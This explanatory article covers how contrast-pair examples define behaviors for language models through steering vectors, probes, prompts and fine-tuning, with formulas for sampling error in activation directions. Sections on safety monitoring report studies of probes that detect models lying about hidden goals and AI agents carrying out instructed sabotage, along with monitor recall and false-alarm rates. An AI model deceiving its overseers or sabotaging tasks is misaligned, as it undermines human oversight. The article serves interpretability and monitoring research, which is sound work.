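# How Few Examples Suffice to Define a Behavior for a Language Model, and When That Fails

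## What it means to define a behavior by examples

People who study or deploy language models often want to measure or change a particular behavior, such as honesty, refusal of harmful requests, or appetite for risk. Nobody has a formula for honesty that a computer could apply, so researchers write or collect examples, some that show the behavior and some that do not, and use a standard procedure to turn them into a tool. The tool may be a direction in the model's internal numbers, a trained detector, a prompt, or a modified copy of the model. It then serves as the working definition of the behavior. If a developer reports that its monitor found no deception, "deception" may cover only what resembles the monitor's training examples.

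*Myopic reward*, for example, is the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. The Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of test questions that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2022, contain a thousand items on it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) uses an item that offers 100 dollars after one week (option A) or 10 dollars now (option B). Two copies of this item, one ending with the answer "A" and the other with "B", form a contrast pair, meaning two inputs that are identical except for the last letter. The copy ending in "B" is the positive example because it shows the impatient choice.

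### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens and adds its result to the existing vector. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

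An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Braun used Llama 2-7B-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, to keep the results comparable with earlier experiments. The model has 32 layers, and each activation is 4,096 numbers long.

Because the layers mix information across tokens, the activation at the letter "B" in the dollar item reflects the question and the fact that B stands for taking the money now, as well as the letter itself. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, plotted such activations for several behaviors and found that positive and negative answers start to form separate clusters about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal, the separation was abrupt, with none visible at layer 9 and a clear one at layer 10.

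### Directions and steering vectors

Subtracting the activation at "A" from the activation at "B", at the same layer, gives a vector with 4,096 coordinates. The subtraction removes most of what the two inputs share. It leaves the difference between taking the money and waiting for it, but unfortunately also the difference between the letters A and B, along with anything peculiar to this item (dollars, a week, a tenfold gain).

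Researchers average over many pairs to shrink these extras:

s = (1/N) Σ [ a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ]

Here N is the number of pairs, xᵢ is the i-th question, yᵢ⁺ is the answer that shows the behavior, yᵢ⁻ is the other answer, and a(…) is the activation at the answer letter. Subtracting the mean of the negative activations from the mean of the positive ones gives the same vector, which is why it is called the difference-in-means direction.

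Averaging removes only what varies from pair to pair. If the impatient answer were always B, the average would still include the effect of the letter, however many pairs were used. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore randomised which letter marks the behavior. This precaution matters because Panickssery and colleagues found that activations in this format can always be separated by letter, whether or not they can also be separated by behavior.

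The direction, s, serves as a steering vector when it is added to the model's activations. As the model generates text, code replaces the activation a at the chosen layer with a + λs, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The multiplier λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes the model away from the behavior. Panickssery and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 13B Chat on 50 held-out questions. The average probability of the impatient answer was 0.49 without steering, 0.66 with λ = 1 and 0.44 with λ = −1. Much larger multipliers make the text worse.

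The technique began with far less data. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the single word "Love" and again on "Hate", recording the activations entering one layer each time. They subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, scaled the difference, and added it to the activations at a chosen position in an unrelated prompt. The unsteered model completed "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model completed it with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." When they added a vector for weddings at the most effective layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it.

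One pair was enough for the topic of weddings, but a disposition such as impatience may not show in a text's vocabulary the way a topic does. Later in 2023, Panickssery and colleagues reported that the single-pair method did not work consistently across behaviors or when the prompt changed. They used between 290 and 1,000 pairs per behavior instead (950 for myopic reward), reasoning that hundreds of varied pairs leave less noise in the vector, and they added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Most later experiments on steering reliability start from this method, which they named contrastive activation addition.

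### Probes and their scores

A probe uses the same activations for detection. Training one means labeling the dollar item's "B" activation 1 and its "A" activation 0, labeling the other items the same way, and fitting a logistic regression. The regression multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. The weights also form a direction. The difference-in-means direction depends only on the centers of the two clusters, but the regression also takes their shapes into account, so its direction can differ and can separate long, slanted clusters much better.

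*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes this single-layer, single-token linear probe as the most studied kind. The paper's strongest detector is a small neural network that takes input from six layers and many tokens at once.

Reports on probes often give the AUROC, which measures how well a probe's scores separate two groups of answers. Suppose a probe for impatience gives four impatient answers the scores 90, 80, 60 and 30, and ten patient answers the scores 85, 50, 40, 35, 25, 20, 15, 10, 8 and 5. There are 40 ways to pair an impatient answer with a patient one, and the impatient answer has the higher score in 34 of them, so the AUROC is 34/40, or 0.85. Random scoring would average 0.5, and a perfect probe would get 1.

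If the people who read the alarms can tolerate a 10% false positive rate, they can set the threshold just above 50. This flags one patient answer (the 85) and three of the four impatient ones, so recall is 75%. If they accept no false alarms, the threshold has to rise above 85 and recall drops to 25%, although the AUROC is still 0.85.

For a safety monitor, recall at a fixed false positive rate usually matters more than AUROC. A monitor that checks a million harmless actions a day at a 1% false positive rate raises 10,000 false alarms daily. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their detector on a hard case in which two models give the same denial that they have a hidden goal, but only one is lying. The detector reached an AUROC of 99.5%, with 94% recall at a 3% false positive rate.

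### Few-shot prompts and fine-tuning sets

The dollar item can also go straight into a prompt. The prompt shows the item with the answer "B", then four more items that each have the impatient answer, and ends with a new question whose answer is left blank. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used five worked examples this way in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The model is not trained on the examples, so they define the behavior only while they are in the prompt.

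Fine-tuning makes it permanent. Training continues on the same items, and each step adjusts the weights so that "B" becomes a more probable answer to the dollar question. Panickssery and colleagues did this with the very pairs they had used for their steering vectors, which allows a direct comparison in Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Llama 2 7B Chat, myopic reward | Probability of the impatient answer, multiple choice | Impatience of free-text answers (GPT-4 rating, 0 to 10) |
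|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.75 | 1.65 |
| Steering vector, λ = 1 | 0.73 | 4.38 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.99 | 3.50 |
| Fine-tuned and steered | 0.99 | 6.16 |

Fine-tuning produced the intended answer on nearly all the multiple-choice questions, where the steering vector had no useful effect. In free text, the steering vector had the larger effect. Each figure comes from only 50 test questions, and Panickssery and colleagues did not tune the fine-tuning settings, so the gap in the right-hand column calls for some caution. Still, one set of examples produced two working definitions of impatience, and which looks better depends on the test.

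A broader comparison had similar results. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gave a range of methods 144 examples for each of 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting a concept. But many of the concepts were more like "Golden Gate Bridge" than honesty, so the ranking may not apply to dispositions.

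### Stability, validity and generalization

A direction or probe is stable if another sample of examples would have produced the same one. It is valid if it tracks the intended behavior rather than something that happened to accompany it. It generalizes if it still works in settings unlike the examples. People easily confuse these properties because a vector that comes out the same every time feels like a discovery about the model.

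Braun and colleagues found that a vector can be stable across different sets of examples and still fail to produce the intended behavior on many inputs. They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. With 200 to 500 training examples in a fixed format, redrawing the examples gave nearly the same vector, with a cosine above 0.99. Yet across 36 behaviors, about a third of test inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that adding the vector made the intended answer *less* likely relative to the alternative. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. More examples of the same kind could hardly help, since the choice of examples already made little difference to the vector.

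Tan and colleagues found that the vector had partly picked up the answer letters. They had balanced A and B across the examples, so the letter should have canceled out of the average. But for many behaviors the vector still worked better when the intended answer had one particular letter, and which letter that was varied by behavior. Myopic reward was one of the datasets where inputs fell into two clusters, and the vector affected each cluster quite differently. Braun gives more weight to the possibility that the model may not represent some behaviors along any single direction, in which case the average works poorly for many inputs. These explanations can both be true. The vectors were still related to the behaviors, since their average effect was positive in all seven prompt formats that Braun and colleagues tried.

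Researchers who report that a vector is stable have to say what they varied. Vectors from the same questions in different formats (with or without an instruction, worked examples or a filled-in answer) had cosines as low as 0.07, close to perpendicular.

Validity can also fail in a way that is harder to notice. Contrast pairs usually contain the answer already, so a probe trained on them learns to recognize an impatient choice after it has been written. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, tested whether such probes can predict a choice before the model makes it. They used newer models that reason at length before answering, and their tests included the myopic-reward items. Probes trained on final answers predicted the eventual choice poorly from the earlier reasoning, and clearly worse than probes trained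 on the reasoning steps. The gap narrowed toward the end of the reasoning. A team that trains its probe on completed decisions has therefore defined the wrong behavior if it wants to stop bad decisions before they happen.

The results on generalization are better. Tan and colleagues extracted vectors under ordinary prompts and applied them under prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Behaviors that could be steered well in the original setting could mostly be steered well in the new one (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5), though somewhat less strongly. Vectors also tended, weakly, to transfer best between settings where the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a drawback, because people usually steer a model to get behavior it does not show on its own.

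### Why safety work runs short of examples

Anyone can write a thousand questions about impatience, but genuine cases of a model sabotaging its user's project, or lying to its developers unprompted, are hard to find. Hollinsworth and colleagues state that "models rarely spontaneously deceive", so their dataset of 163,016 transcripts is, as they say themselves, largely artificial. About three quarters of it consists of existing datasets with an added follow-up question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately, and a true or false reply. Another 18% comes from models that played deception games, were instructed or pressured to lie, or took on disreputable personas.

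It still works well. Their strongest probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% at detecting sabotage by AI agents in a set of simulated workplaces. But the saboteurs had instructions to carry out a hidden task, so the positive examples in the test set were constructed too.

When a developer does find real failures, the sample is subject to selection bias. Anthropic cautions that it found the failures in its audits by searching for them, often in scenarios tailored to the models under test, and that its estimates of how often they occur are rough. A safety team can therefore have either many constructed examples of doubtful validity or a few real ones, and a different few might have led it to a different conclusion.

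## Sampling error in a direction computed from n examples

A developer can estimate in advance the sampling error of a difference-in-means direction, which is how much the direction would change if it were computed from different examples of the same kind. The estimate depends on the number of examples, the number of dimensions, and the distance between the two classes of activations relative to the scatter within each class. It doesn't cover other errors, and sampling error can be almost zero even when all the examples show the wrong behavior.

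### From examples to a cosine

For refusal, the positive examples are harmful prompts and the negative examples are harmless ones. Suppose there is a true direction r of length δ, equal to the difference between the two classes' mean activations over infinitely many prompts. Within each class, activations vary around their mean with standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates. The separation ρ (rho) is δ/σ, the distance between the class means in within-class standard deviations.

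With n examples per class, the developer gets r̂ = r + e, where e is the error. Averaging n independent values divides their variance by n, so each class mean has an error variance of σ²/n in every coordinate. Subtracting one mean from the other adds the two variances, which gives 2σ²/n. The squared length of e is the sum over all d coordinates, or about 2dσ²/n.

In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. So r and e form the legs of a right triangle with r̂ as the hypotenuse, and the cosine between r̂ and r is the length of r divided by the length of r̂:

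cos(r̂, r) ≈ δ / √(δ² + 2dσ²/n) = 1/√(1 + 2/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

The accuracy of the computed direction depends only on κ (kappa). At κ = 2, the error is as long as the true direction, and the cosine between the computed and true directions is 0.71. The cosine rises to 0.95 at κ = 20 and 0.995 at κ = 200. Extra dimensions lower κ because each one adds error.

Nobody has r, so nobody can measure this cosine directly. What a developer can do is split the examples of each class in half, compute a direction from each half, and compare the two. Each half has n/2 examples per class, so the squared length of its error doubles to 4dσ²/n. The two errors are independent and nearly perpendicular to each other, which leaves r as the only thing the two directions share:

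split-half cosine ≈ δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n) = 1/(1 + 4/κ)

The split-half cosine is lower than the full-sample direction's cosine with the true direction, because each half has fewer examples and both halves give noisy directions. A formula that Spearman and Brown published in 1910 for mental tests converts one into the other. If the split-half cosine is h, the full-sample direction has an expected cosine of √(2h/(1+h)) with the true direction. Substituting 1/(1 + 4/κ) for h gives exactly 1/√(1 + 2/κ). *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses the same formula to convert the agreement between random halves of the human respondents into the highest correlation that a noise-free prediction could reach.

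### How far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie

The value of ρ has to be measured from real activations. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, measured it for refusal to test whether a direction computed on a full-precision model survives quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Varshney first needed to know how closely directions computed from different samples of examples agree on the same model, in order to recognize a change caused by quantization.

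The split-half formula was accurate to within 0.0015 in all eleven simulated settings, where κ ranged from 0.77 to 627. Two of these settings had 4,096 dimensions and κ = 12.5, one with 512 examples per class and ρ = 10, the other with 2,048 and ρ = 5. Both gave a split-half cosine of 0.758.

For the real measurement, Varshney ran 256 harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection and 256 harmless ones from the Alpaca instruction set through Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model with 1,536 dimensions. Across six layers, ρ ranged from 33 to 61. The formula gives split-half cosines of 0.978 to 0.994 for this range, and the measured cosines were within 0.0008 of the formula's values at every layer. The table below shows four of the layers, and its last column applies the first formula to the measured κ.

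| Layer | ρ | Per-dimension separation (ρ/√d) | Split-half cosine, measured | Expected cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.3 | 0.88 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| 12 | 32.9 | 0.84 | 0.979 | 0.994 |
| 16 | 61.3 | 1.57 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| 24 | 56.1 | 1.43 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

Per-dimension separation is the figure to compare across models, because ρ grows with √d even when the geometry stays the same. κ is n times the squared per-dimension separation.

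Real activations scatter much more in some directions than in others, and σ is an average over coordinates, so a ρ of 61 does not mean that the two clusters are 61 standard deviations apart along the refusal direction. The formula still works because the length of the error depends, to a first approximation, only on the total scatter.

ρ also depends on the example set as much as on the model. In a first run, many of Varshney's harmless prompts lacked the passage they referred to ("Summarize the given passage," with no passage). Repairing them lowered ρ from 40.9 to 34.3 at layer 4 and raised it from 54.9 to 59.0 at layer 20. Harmful and harmless prompts from two separate collections probably also differ in style and topic, and these differences add to the distance between the means. Refusal measured this way may therefore be an easy case.

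### What a cosine of 0.996 can mean

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared refusal directions in Llama 2 7B before and after compression. Two quantization methods gave directions with a cosine similarity of 0.996 to the original. Pruning, which sets unimportant weights to zero, gave similarities of 0.34 to 0.54. They concluded that quantized models stay safer than pruned ones because they keep the original refusal mechanism.

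Two directions computed from different halves of the same data, in the same model, can differ enough to give 0.996, depending on n, even though that value looks like near-perfect preservation. Nobody has measured ρ this way for this model, so Varshney carried over the layer-16 value from Qwen, assuming either that ρ stays at 61.3 in the wider model or that the per-dimension separation stays at 1.565. The row for 128 prompts uses the same formula.

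| Prompts per class | Split-half cosine if ρ carries over | Split-half cosine if per-dimension separation carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.958 | 0.984 |
| 128 | 0.967 | 0.987 |
| 256 | 0.983 | 0.994 |
| 512 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| 1,024 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

With 100 prompts per class, 0.996 is well above what two halves would give. With 1,024 prompts per class, it is no higher than two halves would give, and it is lower under the second assumption. Varshney states that n is unreported, but Chhabra and Khalili describe using 128 training prompts per class to find their directions. With 128, 0.996 is above both estimates.

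The split-half comparison gives no reason to think the direction moved, but it is weak evidence that quantization preserved it. The original and quantized models processed the same prompts, so most of the sampling error is common to both directions and cancels out when they are compared. An unchanged direction should therefore score close to 1, which makes the split-half cosine an easy threshold to beat. The low cosines for pruning are far outside sampling error at this n, though in the pruned Llama 2 models the selection procedure also picked a different token position, which may account for some of the gap.

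Varshney ran a stricter comparison with 89 prompts per class. The direction from the 8-bit copy of the Qwen model had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original, and the direction from the 4-bit copy had a cosine of 0.9647. Varshney compared each value with the split-half cosine inside the same quantized copy, because rounding the weights affects prompts differently and so adds noise. In the 4-bit copy, the split-half cosine was 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052 across random splits. Because 0.9647 is more than two standard deviations lower, Varshney concluded that the direction had rotated. For the 8-bit copy, Varshney concluded only that the test found no rotation, since the two-standard-deviation rule cannot detect a drop smaller than about 0.01.

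Comparisons between different directions also need the split-half cosine as a reference. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares a direction for patients whose risk a model missed with one for patients it wrongly flagged, and judges their cosine against the split-half cosine for each direction. It calls this reference a ceiling and Varshney calls it a floor, but both terms refer to the agreement expected when only the sample differs.

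### How many examples a given accuracy takes

Solving the first formula for n gives the number of examples per class that a target cosine c requires:

n = 2c² / ((1 − c²) · s²), where s is the per-dimension separation

For a target of 0.95 this is about 18.5/s². The table rounds up to whole examples.

| Per-dimension separation | n for cosine 0.90 | n for cosine 0.95 | n for cosine 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
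| 1.565 (refusal, layer 16) | 4 | 8 | 41 |
| 0.839 (refusal, layer 12) | 13 | 27 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 75 | 395 |
| 0.1 | 853 | 1,852 | 9,851 |

At the separation Varshney found in layer 16, one harmful and one harmless prompt give an expected cosine of 0.74, and eight of each give 0.95. At a separation of 0.1, one of each gives 0.07, which is close to a random direction, and reaching 0.95 takes about 1,850 of each. The required number grows with the inverse square of the separation, so a behavior with half the separation needs four times as many examples. There is therefore no general answer to how many examples are enough, even for one model and one target accuracy, because moving from layer 16 to layer 12 more than triples the number.

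An inaccurate direction can still make a good detector. Along the estimated direction, the distance between the class means shrinks from ρ to ρ times the cosine, while the scatter stays at σ if it is equal in all directions. With d = 1,536, a per-dimension separation of 0.1 and 100 examples per class, the expected cosine is only 0.58, but ρ is 3.9, so the classes still lie 2.3 standard deviations apart along the estimated direction. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.94 on new examples, against 0.997 for the true direction. *When predict can also explain* (2024) applies an existing theory to this kind of classifier, built from the difference between two class means, and finds that its error falls steadily with more examples and rises with irrelevant noise. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the direction is accurate. Inaccuracy matters for steering because the developer adds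 the whole vector, including its error, to the activations.

### Contrast pairs

The calculation so far assumes that positive and negative examples are drawn independently. In a contrast pair, both examples come from the same question, so they share much of their variation, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part. If the question accounts for nine tenths of the within-class variance and affects both examples equally, the variance of the differences is a tenth of what it would be for unrelated examples.

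So for pairs it is better to start from the differences themselves. Let m be their true mean and let τ (tau) be their total variance, added up over all coordinates, divided by the squared length of m. The average of n pairs has an error with squared length τ/n times that of m, and the same right triangle gives

cos(average of n pairs, m) ≈ 1/√(1 + τ/n)

If every pair differs by exactly the same vector, τ is 0 and a single pair is enough. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) uses this idealized case to show that the mean of differences recovers the vector exactly, while several other methods of computing a steering vector may not. For unrelated examples, τ equals 2d/ρ² and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

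The convergence curves that Braun measured for most behaviors in Llama 2 allow τ to be as high as about 24. At that value, the direction computed from a single pair has an expected cosine of 0.2 with the true direction, an angle of nearly 80 degrees. The expected cosine rises to 0.62 with 15 pairs and 0.93 with 150, and reaching 0.95 takes about 220 pairs.

τ can also be estimated from two quantities that Braun plotted. The first is the cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector, which is about 1/√(1 + τ) for a typical pair when the vector is computed from many pairs. The second is the ratio of each difference's length to the vector's length. The square of this ratio is 1 + τ, so if the differences are typically five times as long as their mean, τ is about 24. In Braun's data, the ratio was close to 1 for the behaviors that steered best and higher for those that steered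 badly.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a closely related ratio, the squared distance between class means divided by the summed variances of the two classes. For unpaired data, this ratio is 1/τ. They built artificial activations in which one chosen direction separated the classes and many overlapping features acted as noise, and drew 400 pairs in each of 6,000 runs. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and the true direction. The formula predicts a close relationship here, because only τ can change the expected cosine when the number of pairs is fixed. The ratio did not depend on how strongly the noise features overlapped, and it was only weakly related to how many were active at once.

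Across six real models and 38 datasets, the same ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well the vector steered. This is consistent with some vectors steering badly because they are poor estimates. But Bhattarai and Alhanai point out that their evidence is correlational, and a low ratio can also mean that the model has no consistent direction.

### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that the examples are independent. If they come in families, such as several pairs on one topic, the members of a family share part of their error, and averaging them does not remove that shared part. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) uses such a set, with 100 sentiment pairs on 25 topics. If the four pairs on each topic were near copies, the set would carry only as much information as 25 independent pairs. With τ = 24, the expected cosine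 would be 0.71 rather than the 0.90 expected from 100 independent pairs.

A split-half test that puts two near copies in opposite halves counts their shared error as agreement. The sentiment researchers therefore split the examples by topic, keeping all pairs on a topic in the same half. If one person or one model wrote all the examples, the entire set may be one family, and then no split can reveal the shared error.

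The other assumption is that there is one true direction. Suppose half the examples activate one direction in the model and half activate another, equally long and perpendicular to the first. The average converges on a vector midway between them, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. Adding examples makes the average more stable but doesn't bring it closer to either direction. If the set is 80% one kind and 20% the other, the average has a cosine of 0.97 with the majority's direction and 0.24 with the minority's, so the proportions of the set determine which behavior the vector mainly represents.

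The near-perpendicular vectors that Braun and colleagues got from different prompt formats look like a case of this, but sampling error also pushes the cosine between two estimates toward 0, so it has to be ruled out first. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant context changes models' answers, uses the standard correction, in which the observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For directions, the reliability is the cosine between directions computed from two independent samples of the same size. Large sets in a single format gave nearly identical vectors, so the correction barely changes the cosines between formats, and their low values reflect a real difference.

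With few examples, sampling error would have hidden the differences between formats. Fifteen pairs at τ = 24 have a reliability of 0.38, so a true cosine of 0.86, the highest between any two formats, would appear as 0.33. When Braun and colleagues tried sets of 5 to 30 examples, vectors from the same format varied too much for them to detect differences between formats.

The evidence that a behavior has several directions is sometimes less clear. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors for a single behavior, each built from a different kind of cue in the prompt. In Gemma-3 12B, three of them had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, and a fourth aligned with none of the others. But the vectors came from different layers, ranging from 12 to 41 for the three that aligned. When the researchers computed a simpler set of difference-in-means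 vectors at one common layer, the average cosine was 0.88, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from the choice of layer.

### Why a handful of pairs cannot reveal its own error

A developer with five pairs might hope to estimate τ from those five and then read off the expected cosine. The trouble is that τ has the squared length of the true mean in its denominator, and the average of a few pairs is too long. Its squared length includes the error and comes out at about 1 + τ/n times the true value. Dividing by it makes τ look too small, and most of all when n is small. For a true τ of 24, the results are roughly these:

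| Pairs | τ as estimated | Cosine the estimate implies | Actual expected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 9.2 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 150 | 20.7 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The uncorrected estimate of τ tends to stay below n whatever the true value is. If the pairs had nothing in common, so that the true mean were zero, the estimate would still be near n and the implied cosine near 0.71. Five pairs of pure noise are therefore hard to tell apart from five pairs with a real but weak direction.

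*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports this shrinkage in practice, where the raw difference between positive and negative examples became smaller as the example set grew, while steering improved. It concludes that separation measures predict steering poorly, contrary to what Bhattarai and Alhanai found. The two studies could disagree partly because the raw lengths of differences computed from small and large sets are not comparable.

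A developer can correct for sampling error by estimating its contribution to the squared length and subtracting it. Varshney tested this on simulated data with 2,048 dimensions and 256 examples per class. When the true ρ was 3, the uncorrected estimate was 5.00 and the corrected one 2.99. When the true separation was six times smaller (ρ = 0.5), the uncorrected estimate fell only to 4.03, while the corrected one averaged 0.44. In 31% of the runs with ρ = 0.5, though, the subtraction left a negative squared length, which Varshney's procedure replaces with zero. This makes τ infinite, and the developer learns only that a weak direction can't be distinguished from none with the data available.

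With only a handful of real pairs, the correction is even less reliable, because the variance estimate also depends on those pairs and one odd example can dominate it. A split-half test does not solve this problem. Six pairs can be split into threes in only ten ways, all reusing the same data, and at τ = 24 the expected split-half cosine is 0.11. If the scatter lies mostly in some fifty directions, that is smaller than the cosine of about 0.14, positive or negative, that two unrelated vectors typically show by chance.

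## How quickly directions settle in practice

Braun measured how many contrast pairs it takes before a difference-in-means direction stops changing, using 36 behaviors from the Model-Written Evaluations and activations from layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each behavior, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew smaller sets of 15 to 150 pairs in steps of 15, with 25 random draws at each size. The average cosine similarity between the small-set vectors and the reference passed 0.9 at 100 pairs for most behaviors, and 0.95 at 150. Because of this result, Braun used 250 pairs per vector in later experiments.

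The curves come from one old model, one layer and one way of writing the pairs. Braun expects the findings to hold for other models, based on some preliminary runs, but did not test this systematically.

### Correcting for the shared pool

The measured cosines are somewhat too high because Braun drew the small sets from the same 500 pairs that produced the reference. A set of 150 contains 30% of those pairs, so its vector shares some of the reference's sampling error, which raises the cosine between them. A set of all 500 pairs would give a cosine of exactly 1 even if the reference were badly wrong.

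The sampling formula for contrast pairs gives the size of the inflation. In that formula, τ is the relative scatter of the pair differences, and the average of n pairs is about √(1 + τ/n) times as long as the true mean. When the n pairs come from a pool of N, the small-set vector equals the reference plus a deviation that is nearly perpendicular to it. The reference is then one leg of a right triangle and the small-set vector is the hypotenuse:

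measured cosine ≈ √[(1 + τ/N) / (1 + τ/n)]

A measured cosine of 0.95, with n = 150 and N = 500, gives τ ≈ 24.3. The expected cosine with the true direction is then 1/√(1 + 24.3/150), or about 0.93. The table uses the same τ for other set sizes.

| Pairs | Expected cosine with the 500-pair reference | Expected cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
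| 100 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 250 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The correction never exceeds about 0.02 here, so it does not overturn Braun's result. It matters more for a behavior with greater scatter, or for a developer who has only 60 pairs and compares subsets of 40 with the full set. Most of the 36 behaviors scored above 0.95 at 150 pairs. For those, τ is at most about 24.3 and the corrections are smaller.

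### Why behaviors that settle fast are easier to steer

Braun repeated the test with sets of 10 to 100 pairs and colored each behavior's curve by its *steerability*, a measure that Tan and colleagues introduced. It is based on logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Researchers subtract the other answer's logit from the intended answer's logit and average the difference over the test questions. They then plot this average against the steering multiplier λ and take the slope of the best-fitting line as the steerability.

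The curves generally rose faster for more steerable behaviors. Braun judged this by eye, but calculated correlations for a closely related quantity, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Behaviors with higher average cosines were more steerable and had fewer anti-steerable inputs, and both relationships were statistically significant.

Agreement among the pairs explains why the direction settles quickly and why it steers well. If changing the answer from patient to impatient shifts the activations in nearly the same way for every question, a few questions are enough to find the shift. Adding it to the activations for a new question then gives a result close to what the model would compute for an impatient answer. If the shift is different for every question, the average takes many questions to settle, and even then it fits few of them.

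The lengths of the differences show how much the pairs disagree. Even for the most steerable behaviors, a typical pair's difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, which puts it about 60 degrees from that vector. For the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, which puts it more than 75 degrees away. The square of the length ratio is about 1 + τ, so τ is about 3 for the most steerable behaviors and above 15 for the least. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction would then take about 28 pairs for the most steerable behaviors and at least 140 for the least.

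The vectors for slow-settling behaviors were good estimates of the average difference, since Braun steered with vectors from 250 pairs, and at that size even a τ of 24.3 gives an expected cosine of 0.95. The steering was bad because the average difference represented individual questions poorly.

Part of the correlation with steerability comes from vector length. When differences point in many directions, they cancel and leave a short average, which has less effect at the same λ. This can't explain the anti-steerable inputs, because shortening a vector weakens its effect without reversing it.

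Fast settling is also easy to produce artificially. Braun added an instruction to each prompt, encouraging the behavior in the positive examples and discouraging it in the negative ones, and recorded the activation just before the answer. For most behaviors, vectors from only 10 such pairs already had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector, but they steered no better than the other vectors. They probably settled quickly because the instructions add much the same difference to every pair, whether or not the behavior does. The comparison may be slightly unfair to these vectors, since Braun tested all of them on prompts in the original format. A developer can't take quick settling as a sign of a good vector without knowing what the pairs have in common.

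### Whether separation predicts steering

Bhattarai and Alhanai found the same link between agreement and steerability in newer models, two each from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Their 38 datasets cover personas, truthfulness and safety. The correlation between Braun's average cosine and steerability ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 across models. Their signal-to-noise ratio, which they had also tested on artificial activations, correlated slightly better, at 0.69 to 0.82 within single models and 0.76 overall.

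Each data point in these correlations is one dataset at one layer, so some of the relationship could come from differences between layers that are shared by all datasets. Bhattarai and Alhanai checked this by removing each layer's average effect, and the correlation was still 0.74. They also tested the ratio's numerator alone, which is the squared length of the steering vector. On the persona datasets, it predicted steerability less well than the full ratio in five of the six models, so vector length explains only part of the relationship.

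By contrast, Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found almost no correlation (−0.045) between steering success and the separation of positive and negative examples. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, ranging from heavy use of em dashes to neuroticism, deception and impersonating Marie Curie. With 50 behaviors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so chance alone does not explain the difference from 0.76.

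The two studies measured different things:

| | Bhattarai and Alhanai | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Squared distance between class means, divided by within-class scatter | Difference between positive and negative examples, with no mention of dividing by scatter |
| Outcome | Change in logit difference per unit of λ | Average score for the trait, 0 to 100, from GPT-4.1 |
| Task | Choice between two answers | Free text |
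| Data | Many layers of six models | Layer 15 of one model |

It is unclear whether the predictor in the right-hand column is a property of the activations, because Bas and Novak describe it once as the mean activation difference and once as the difference in trait scores between the positive and negative examples. Under either description, it isn't divided by the scatter, so it can't distinguish a large, consistent difference from a large, erratic one.

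The outcome measures differ just as much. An average trait score includes whatever the model would have done without steering, whereas steerability is a slope and doesn't depend on the starting level. A behavior that steering raises from 70 to 75 therefore gets a higher average score than one it raises from 10 to 60, although the vector had ten times the effect on the second.

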